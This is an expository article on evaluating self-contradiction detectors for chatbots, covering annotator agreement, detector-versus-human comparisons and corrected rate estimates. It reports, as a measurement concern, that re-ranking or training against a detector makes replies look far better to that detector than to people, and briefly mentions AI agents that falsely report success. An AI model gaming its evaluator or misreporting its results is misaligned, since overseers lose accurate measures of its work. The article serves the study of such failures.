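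Agreement was lower among the thirty people who rated conversations for Abdulhai and colleagues. They scored each excerpt from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), and the researchers counted 4 or more as consistent. According to the paper's results table, two raters agreed 72.9% of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.303. The main text gives 69.2% and 0.063 without explaining the difference. The ratings also covered conflicts with an assigned persona, so these figures don't measure agreement on self-contradiction alone.

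Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that their judge was more reliable than the human raters because it agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The comparison may partly explain this result, since the consensus of several raters evens out their individual mistakes and is easier to match than one other rater. A judge can also give consistent ratings that are wrong.

Annotators agreed much more closely in *VISTA*, with an alpha of 0.832, which is high for this kind of task. Three linguistics undergraduates, trained for a little over an hour, labelled the claims in 140 conversations. A language model had already split the turns into claims, which the annotators could edit, add to or delete.

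However, the annotators labelled only eight of the final 888 claims as contradicted. The others were verifiable (418), out of scope (227), lacking evidence (213) or abstentions (22). If the annotators had disagreed about all eight, alpha would have been only about 0.014 lower than if they had agreed on them all. The "contradicted" label also covered conflicts with a reference document, so even fewer may have been self-contradictions.

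Eight is especially low given that the researchers deliberately included 20 conversations in which a detector had predicted a contradiction. The annotators evidently rejected many of those predictions.

The alpha also leaves out disagreements about what the assistant claimed, because it covers only claims that the annotators worded in the same or nearly the same way. On average, two annotators' lists shared 75% of their combined claims. If one annotator lists the presupposition that the museum is open on Monday and another doesn't, they may disagree about whether there is a contradiction without affecting the alpha.

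Zheng and colleagues reported no agreement coefficient for CDCONV. Two annotators labelled each conversation, and if they disagreed, a third discussed it with them until they agreed. The researchers also checked 100 conversations from each batch and sent the batch back for correction until at least 95% of the sample passed. They acknowledged that annotators' criteria varied and needed calibrating. The 95% pass rate therefore shows that the annotators had learned to apply the researchers' standard, but not how often two people would agree without that guidance.

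For CONTRADOC, Li and colleagues reported that annotators agreed 88% of the time on how far apart the conflicting statements were, but did not report how often annotators agreed that the statements conflicted at all.

### What readers miss

Agreement figures usually come from annotators who know where to look. CONTRADOC's annotators, for example, saw both conflicting statements highlighted. A reader without such help has to remember the first statement when they reach the second.

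Li and colleagues cite psychological studies by Otero and Kintsch (1992) and Graesser and McMahen (1993) as evidence that people have difficulty noticing contradictions in unfamiliar informative texts, particularly when the contradictory statements are far apart.

The researchers then had new annotators read documents without highlighting, 75 contradictory and 75 not, and quote evidence for any contradiction they reported. One person read each document.

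| Reader | Flagged, of 75 contradictory documents | Located the contradiction | False alarms, of 75 other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 26 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 8 | 23 |

Human annotators missed 48 of the 75 contradictions that other annotators had accepted when they saw them highlighted. The first group's verdicts had a kappa of only 0.23 with the answer key. GPT-4 did slightly better on both measures.

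Annotators who read a long transcript once and mark what they notice will probably miss many contradictions. When a detector finds one of these, researchers will count it as a false alarm, so the detector's measured precision will be too low. They won't count the contradictions that the detector misses too, so its measured recall could easily be too high.

### Benchmarks without the disputed cases

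Nie and colleagues used only unanimously confirmed contradictions in DECODE's validation and test sets, so that the labels wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion. But this removed about a third of the conversations they had checked, which were the ones people found doubtful.

An auditor can't discard the disputed turns in a transcript. Suppose a detector is right about 90% of clear cases and 60% of disputed ones. It would score 90% on a benchmark of clear cases, but only 80% on the auditor's cases if a third of them were disputed. The right answer to a disputed case also depends partly on how contradiction is defined, so a detector may lose points even when it follows a reasonable rule.

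Filtering also distorts the comparison between detectors and people. Nie and colleagues kept only test examples on which at least three annotators agreed, which guaranteed a perfect human score. They then cite this agreement as evidence of a large gap in ability between their detectors and humans. A fair comparison would need annotators who hadn't helped select the test set, and it should include the disputed examples.

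Items that all annotators label the same way are still useful for finding gross errors, since a detector that fails on them is unlikely to do well on disputed ones. A better benchmark would also keep the disputed items, record how many annotators chose each label, and report results for unanimous and disputed items separately.

### How detectors compare with people

In chatbot conversations, Nie and colleagues' classifier flagged 74.3% of the chatbot messages that three annotators had agreed were contradictory, but only 5.5% of the messages written by people.

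That contrast makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because people and chatbots write differently and the classifier may have responded partly to style. The chatbots' other messages are a better comparison. The classifier's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 10.5% of these, nearly twice the rate for human messages. Some of those flags may have been reasonable, since these messages would include any that only one or two annotators considered contradictory.

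The classifier was also fairly good at comparing chatbots. Its average score for each chatbot had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of that chatbot's messages that people marked as contradictory. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a detector that reported three times the true rate for every chatbot would still have a perfect correlation of 1. The result therefore supports using the classifier to rank these chatbots, but not reading its average score as a contradiction rate. The ranking might fail for chatbots that make different kinds of mistakes.

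Language models can do the same job without special training, but the evidence on how closely they match people is mixed. *Dialogue You Can Trust* (Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with human judges on conversations between students and four chatbots. The conversations came from ABC-Eval, a 2023 dataset in which trained crowd workers marked each chatbot message for errors such as self-contradiction and incorrect facts. The paper's summary describes self-contradiction as a weakness of GPT-4o, but in the detailed results GPT-4o was close to the human judges on self-contradiction, with no significant difference.

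The scoring rule makes even the favourable result hard to interpret. When two human judges disagreed, Ebubechukwu and colleagues used the judgement that matched GPT-4o's. With a yes-or-no label, one of the two always matches, so every disputed case counted as agreement with GPT-4o. If the judges disagreed about 20% of messages, choosing labels by coin toss would match the selected human label 60% of the time instead of 50%.

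The choice of annotator can affect a detector's measured accuracy as much as the choice of model. For *Soda-Eval* (2024), three people per example checked whether GPT-4 had correctly identified problems in chatbot responses. On average they considered 86% of its detections correct, but the figure for individual annotators ranged from 77% to 91%, and the average kappa between annotators was only 0.359. The test covered conversational problems in general, so the figures for contradictions could differ.

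In a separate task, the annotators rated the overall quality of responses, then revised their ratings with GPT-4's assistance. Agreement among them rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and their correlation with GPT-4's ratings rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The assistance may have helped them catch real oversights, but it may also have biased them towards GPT-4's ratings, in which case the higher agreement is not evidence that those ratings were right.

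Newer models have done well on broader tasks. *VISTA* compared its pipeline's labels with the human consensus on the 888 claims. With GPT-5, the pipeline matched the consensus on 81.5% of claims. It also matched on 92.5% of turns, where the only question was whether everything in the turn was verifiable. Always giving the more common answer would have matched on 83.3% of turns, and the pipeline matched on only 79.7% with Llama 3.1 70B.

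*Connecting the Dots* (2026), a benchmark for memory in long conversations, reports even closer agreement. A GPT-4o judge matched expert verdicts on 238 of 240 answers, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 93% agreement. But these judges only had to decide whether an answer to a given question was correct, not search a transcript for conflicting statements, so a contradiction judge still needs to be checked against human annotators.

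### When a detector selects the replies

A detector can agree with human annotators much less once a chatbot's developers use it to choose or train the chatbot's replies than it did on ordinary replies. Nie and colleagues tested this with BlenderBot, a 2020 chatbot. They had it write several candidate replies at points taken from earlier conversations, half of which had led to a contradiction. Their classifier then ranked the candidates least likely to be contradictory first. Three people also judged whether the chosen replies contradicted the conversation.

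The researchers generated candidate replies in two ways. Beam search keeps the ten most probable replies, while top-k sampling draws each word at random from the 40 most probable, which gives more varied replies.

| How BlenderBot produced the reply | Classifier's contradiction rate | People's contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Beam search, re-ranked by the classifier | 22.7% | 32.0% |
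| Top-k sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Top-k sampling, re-ranked by the classifier | 1.1% | 25.6% |

Before re-ranking, the classifier found contradictions at nearly the same rate as people did. After re-ranking, the classifier's rate for top-k sampling fell by 96%, while people's fell by only about a fifth, so the replies had improved far less than the classifier's figures suggested. Nie and colleagues expected those figures to be too low, because the same classifier had both chosen the replies and scored them.

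Re-ranking selects replies with low scores, which include both good replies and contradictions that the classifier can't detect. When the candidates varied, at least one nearly always passed. Beam search produced mostly rewordings of the same reply, so the classifier often flagged them all, and re-ranking lowered the rate less.

The classifier's ordinary error rates don't fully explain the result. If it missed about 26% of contradictions and wrongly flagged about 10% of other replies, roughly 12% of the unflagged top-k replies would be contradictory, less than half the share that people found. One likely reason is that its errors cluster. If a conversation tends to produce a kind of contradiction that the classifier can't recognise, many of the candidate replies may contain it. The error rates were also measured on contradictions that three annotators agreed on, and subtler ones are presumably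 easier to miss.

Training a model against a detector carries the same risk, and the risk is probably greater because training can make undetected contradictions more common, not just select them from a few candidates. Abdulhai and colleagues used their LLM judge's scores as the reward for training a simulated chat partner, student and patient. The same judge measured a 20.6% to 58.5% improvement in consistency with the assigned persona, which was the measure they trained on. Human ratings of ten conversations from the trained model supported the improvement, but ten conversations are too few to show whether people would have measured as large a gain as the judge did.

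Anyone who trains a model this way should measure the result with a different detector and with human labels collected after the training. Earlier labels show only how well the detector worked on replies the model wrote before the training.

### A sound annotation procedure

Human labels are most useful when annotators don't have to rely on memory and don't know what the detector decided. The following procedure would meet both conditions.

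1. **Select the turns.** Take a random sample of the turns that the detector flagged and a random sample of those that it didn't. Mix them, and hide which are which. Without the unflagged turns, nobody can tell how many contradictions the detector missed.
2. **Show both passages together.** Put each turn next to the earlier passages on the same subject, with turn numbers and the surrounding messages, including the user's. Somebody has to search the transcript for those passages, preferably with a tool other than the detector being tested. The search should be the same for flagged and unflagged turns, or the layout will reveal the detector's verdict.
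3. **Collect independent labels.** Two annotators each choose "contradiction", "no contradiction" or "unclear". The last label is for cases such as an interview that might be a second interview, where the transcript doesn't settle the matter.
4. **Mark hedges and corrections separately.** In the museum transcript, turn 4 would get "no contradiction" and a mark for its hedge. Turn 5 would get "no contradiction" and a mark for its correction. Researchers who prefer a different definition can then recalculate the results without relabelling anything.
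5. **Settle disagreements, but keep the original labels.** A third annotator can decide disputed cases. The researchers should calculate alpha from the labels as they stood before that decision, and report agreement on contradictions separately, along with how many there were.

Annotators need practice first. Zheng and colleagues gave theirs 50 trial conversations with feedback, which seems a sensible minimum for a task where personal standards vary. *Soda-Eval* found that people had difficulty judging a response when earlier responses already had problems, so it tested only the first flagged response in each dialogue. An auditor interested in the whole transcript can't skip the later responses, but can tell annotators to compare the turn being judged with each earlier passage separately. Turn 3 of the museum transcript, for example, agrees with turn 1 and contradicts turn 2.

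The results should include the "unclear" cases. A researcher can calculate the detector's precision twice, counting these cases first as contradictions and then as harmless. If the two figures are far apart, the researcher should refine the definition of contradiction before working on the detector.

The sample of unflagged pairs usually has to be larger than people expect. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the detector missed 10 contradictions among the 865 pairs it didn't flag, so a random sample of 200 of those would contain about two. It could contain none, which would make the detector's recall look perfect.

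## How is a contradiction rate calculated when some flags are wrong?

Counting a detector's flags gives the true contradiction rate only if its false alarms and misses are equal in number. When contradictions are rare, false alarms usually far outnumber misses, so the count is too high.

In the raw chatbot logs, for example, the best detector that Nie and colleagues tested flagged about 1,182 of 8,933 messages, and 283 of those flags were right. Counting every flag as a contradiction would give a rate of 13.2%, about three times the true rate of 4.3%.

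The other 899 flags were among 8,552 harmless messages, so the specificity is about 89.5%. On a balanced test set, the same specificity and recall (74.3%) would give a precision of about 88% instead of 24%.

These calculations and the examples below use all 8,933 messages as the denominator. That total may include messages from people, although Nie and colleagues scored only the chatbots' messages. If half the messages came from people, the specificity would be about 78% and the base rate 8.5%.

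Newer models have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check citations, estimates that if 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If that share is 0.1%, even an excellent detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be wrong in about half its flags.

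### Longer transcripts collect more false alarms

If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, a turn compared with 50 earlier turns has a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged. The table applies the same assumptions to whole transcripts in which the assistant never contradicts itself.

| Assistant turns | Pairs of turns | Pairs flagged | Turns flagged | Transcripts flagged |
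|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1% | 4% | 36% |
| 30 | 435 | 1% | 13% | 99% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1% | 37% | Over 99.9% |

Comparing claims instead of turns makes this worse. The 79,800 pairs of claims in the earlier example would produce about 800 false alarms.

Real errors aren't independent, because each turn takes part in many comparisons. If a classifier wrongly treats the word "never" as a sign of contradiction, it may flag one turn against several others. The average number of wrongly flagged pairs stays the same, about four in a 30-turn transcript, but they are concentrated in fewer turns and transcripts. The values in the last two columns are therefore probably too high, though the trend is real.

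A detector that takes the maximum over all comparisons therefore needs a stricter threshold in longer transcripts. To limit a turn's chance of a false alarm to 1% over 50 comparisons, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per comparison. The detector could instead compare each turn with a fixed number of retrieved passages. With five passages and a 1% false-alarm rate per comparison, a turn's chance of a false alarm would be about 5% at any transcript length, but the detector would miss contradictions with passages that the search didn't retrieve.

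Long checklists in a judge's prompt have a similar effect. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges that check the output of classroom software. When an answer could fail on any single item in a list, each item added another chance of a false alarm. Rohlfs and colleagues changed the instructions for 11 of their 21 judges to ask whether the answer as a whole showed the fault.

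The choice of unit would affect the contradiction rate even with a perfect detector. Suppose an assistant produces one contradictory pair of turns for every ten turns. A 10-turn transcript then has 1 contradictory pair out of 45 (2.2%), while a 100-turn transcript has 10 out of 4,950 (0.2%), so a rate per pair makes long transcripts look better. A rate per conversation makes them look worse, because they have more chances to include at least one contradiction.

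A rate per turn is usually the fairest way to compare transcripts of different lengths. But later turns have more earlier statements to contradict, so it helps to compare assistants over the same turns, such as 2 to 10. The rate per conversation is more useful for estimating how many users encountered a contradiction.

### The correction formula

The detector flags some of the real contradictions and some of the harmless turns:

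flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

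For the chatbot logs, the calculation is (0.1323 + 0.8949 − 1) ÷ (0.7428 + 0.8949 − 1), or 4.3%. This must equal the true rate here, because the recall and specificity come from the same messages.

Suppose an auditor doesn't have those labels and assumes a specificity of 87%, perhaps from another dataset. The corrected rate falls to about 0.4%, so an error of 2.5 percentage points in the specificity has cut the estimate by nine tenths. A specificity of 86% would give a negative rate, which is impossible.

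The auditor therefore has to measure the error rates on a sample of the transcripts they are scoring, with the same detector and settings. A change of model can alter those rates. Rohlfs and colleagues describe a case in which a vendor upgraded the model behind a judge of factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team found that the judge had changed, not the quality of the answers.

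The sample also has to be large enough. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one film catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when the false-alarm rate is at least a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot logs, the false-alarm rate is 10.5% and the measured rate is 13.2%, a ratio of about eight tenths, so the correction is clearly necessary.

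### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

A corrected rate needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in recall and specificity. Without the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add, its standard error is

SE = √[F(1 − F) ÷ n + (1 − T)² × S(1 − S) ÷ m₀ + T² × R(1 − R) ÷ m₁] ÷ (R + S − 1)

F is the flagged rate, T the corrected rate, S the specificity and R the recall. The detector scored n turns, and people labelled m₀ harmless turns and m₁ contradictory ones. The 95% interval is T plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

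If people label 1,000 random messages from the chatbot logs and find 43 contradictions, the interval runs from 1.0% to 7.5%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity.

Human labels alone, from a random sample, give a contradiction rate of 4.3%, with an interval of 3.0% to 5.6%. This estimate is more precise than the one that uses the detector and the correction formula.

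Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected estimate beats human labels alone. At a true rate of 4.3%, a detector with equal recall and specificity would need about 96% on both, assuming it can score unlimited text. The requirement is lower when about half the items are positive, but none of the seven LLM judges they tested on votes between chatbots met it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It measures the difference between the detector's rate and the human rate in a random sample, then subtracts that difference from the detector's rate on all the transcripts. In the sample of 1,000, the detector would flag about 132 messages and people would find 43 contradictions, so the detector's rate is 8.9 percentage points too high. Subtracting 8.9 points from its 13.2% rate on all the transcripts gives an estimate of 4.3%.

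A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the detector counts:

estimate = H + λ × (F − f)

H is the contradiction rate according to human labels in the labelled sample, f is the rate at which the detector flags that sample, and F is the rate at which it flags the rest of the data. Setting the weight (λ) to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the detector out of the estimate. For the chatbot logs, the best weight is about 0.2 because most of the flags are wrong.

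In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI gives narrower intervals than the correction formula for any imperfect judge, and that PPI++ with the best weight gives narrower intervals still. They tested the methods on users' votes between pairs of chatbots, with about 40 to 50 human labels per pair. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with the correction formula.

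The formula has one advantage over PPI. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased if the base rate differs between the labelled sample and the other transcripts, as long as recall and specificity stay the same. This matters to an auditor who reuses last month's labels after the assistant has improved. Labelling a sample of the current transcripts avoids the difference in base rate.

### Which turns should people check?

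Most randomly chosen turns are harmless, so labelling them reveals little about the detector's correct flags. It is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged turns separately, then weight each group by its share of all turns:

true rate = F × (contradictory share of flagged sample) + (1 − F) × (contradictory share of unflagged sample)

Suppose people check 400 flagged messages and find 96 contradictions (24%), then check 600 unflagged messages and find 8 (1.3%). Flagged messages make up 13.2% of the logs, so the estimated contradiction rate is 0.132 × 0.24 + 0.868 × 0.013, or 4.3%. Pooling the samples without weights would give 104 in 1,000, or 10.4%, because flagged messages make up 40% of the sample.

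*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) uses this weighting. A panel of LLMs found major errors in 6.9% of a sample that deliberately included many risky passages. After weighting, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

The table compares the methods on the chatbot logs. The 1,000 human labels are hypothetical and the intervals are approximate.

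| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's flags alone | 13.2% | 12.5% to 13.9% |
| Human labels of random turns | 4.3% | 3.0% to 5.6% |
| Correction formula | 4.3% | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| PPI | 4.3% | 2.2% to 6.4% |
| PPI++ | 4.3% | 3.1% to 5.4% |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged turns | 4.3% | 3.4% to 5.3% |

The raw count has the narrowest interval, and that interval is the only one that excludes the true rate. Scoring more transcripts would narrow it further without making it more accurate.

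Separate sampling works best, but it is only modestly better than using human labels alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The detector's squared correlation here is about 0.14. A current LLM judge might well do better, but the auditor should test it on their own transcripts.

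Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for rare contradictions, since 15 random turns at a base rate of 4.3% would contain none more often than not. Even if a sample of 200 unflagged turns contains no contradictions, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or up to 116 missed contradictions among the 7,751 unflagged messages in the logs.

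The intervals in the table treat turns as independent, but turns from the same conversation often share a topic and a mistake. A bootstrap can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculating the rate each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It should also redraw the labelled conversations, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the human check.

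The auditor should decide how to choose turns before seeing any labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that most PPI methods assume a fixed sampling scheme. An auditor who checks more turns where contradictions have already been found needs a method designed for adaptive sampling.

### Choosing a threshold

In triage, where reviewers read the flagged turns, the threshold depends mainly on how many turns they can read. The software can rank turns by score and give reviewers the highest-scoring ones first, until they run out of time.

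*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents that wrongly report success. Flagging the top 5% of cases caught 51% of the false reports. Flagging the top 10% caught 72%, and half of those flags were correct. These figures imply that about seven in ten flags in the first 5% were correct, but only about three in ten in the next 5%. Reading the second batch makes sense if missing a false report would have serious consequences.

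For an LLM judge that answers only yes or no, requiring several runs to agree has a similar effect to raising the threshold. Rohlfs and colleagues ran a judge up to five times on each case and sent the case to the main review queue only if every run failed it. They also switched some judges to a different model and told many of them to ignore borderline faults. Together, these changes reduced the flags on a test set from 4,002, of which 24 were right, to 88, of which 43 were right.

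The revised judges also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test. But the team had designed those failures to be unambiguous, so the test doesn't show how many subtle ones the judges missed. Many of the judges saw only one answer at a time, so they couldn't have detected a contradiction between turns.

The best threshold for estimating a rate may be different. Suppose a stricter threshold lowered the chatbot detector's recall from 74% to 50% but raised its specificity from 89.5% to 98%. The detector would miss more contradictions, but the corrected rate's margin of error would fall from 3.2 to about 2.4 percentage points. When contradictions are rare, reducing false alarms can improve the estimate even if recall drops a lot. The auditor should choose the threshold on one set of labelled transcripts and measure the error rates on another, because a threshold looks better than it is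 on the labels used to choose it.

### Comparing two assistants

When comparing two assistants, it is sensible to use the same threshold for both, but the detector's error rates may differ because the assistants write differently. Suppose both contradict themselves in 4.3% of turns, but the detector wrongly flags 10% of one assistant's harmless turns and 13% of the other's, perhaps because the second hedges more. Correcting both with the same error rates would make their contradiction rates appear to differ by about 4.5 percentage points, which is more than either assistant's true rate.

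*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an LLM judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

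The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the gap, 14.9 points, was inaccurate, so even the better method couldn't fully correct for the judge's errors.

This risk remains even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores were most likely to find a nonexistent difference when agreement was "almost perfect". This was true for many measures of agreement on numerical scores. One likely reason is that a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards one assistant can look statistically significant.

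Each assistant therefore needs its own human labels, at least until the auditor has shown that the detector's error rates are similar for both. If the assistants answered the same user messages, the auditor should keep matching conversations together when bootstrapping and calculate an interval for the difference in their contradiction rates. Fiedler also recommends reporting recall and specificity for each assistant, with intervals, so that readers can see whether the detector was equally reliable for both.
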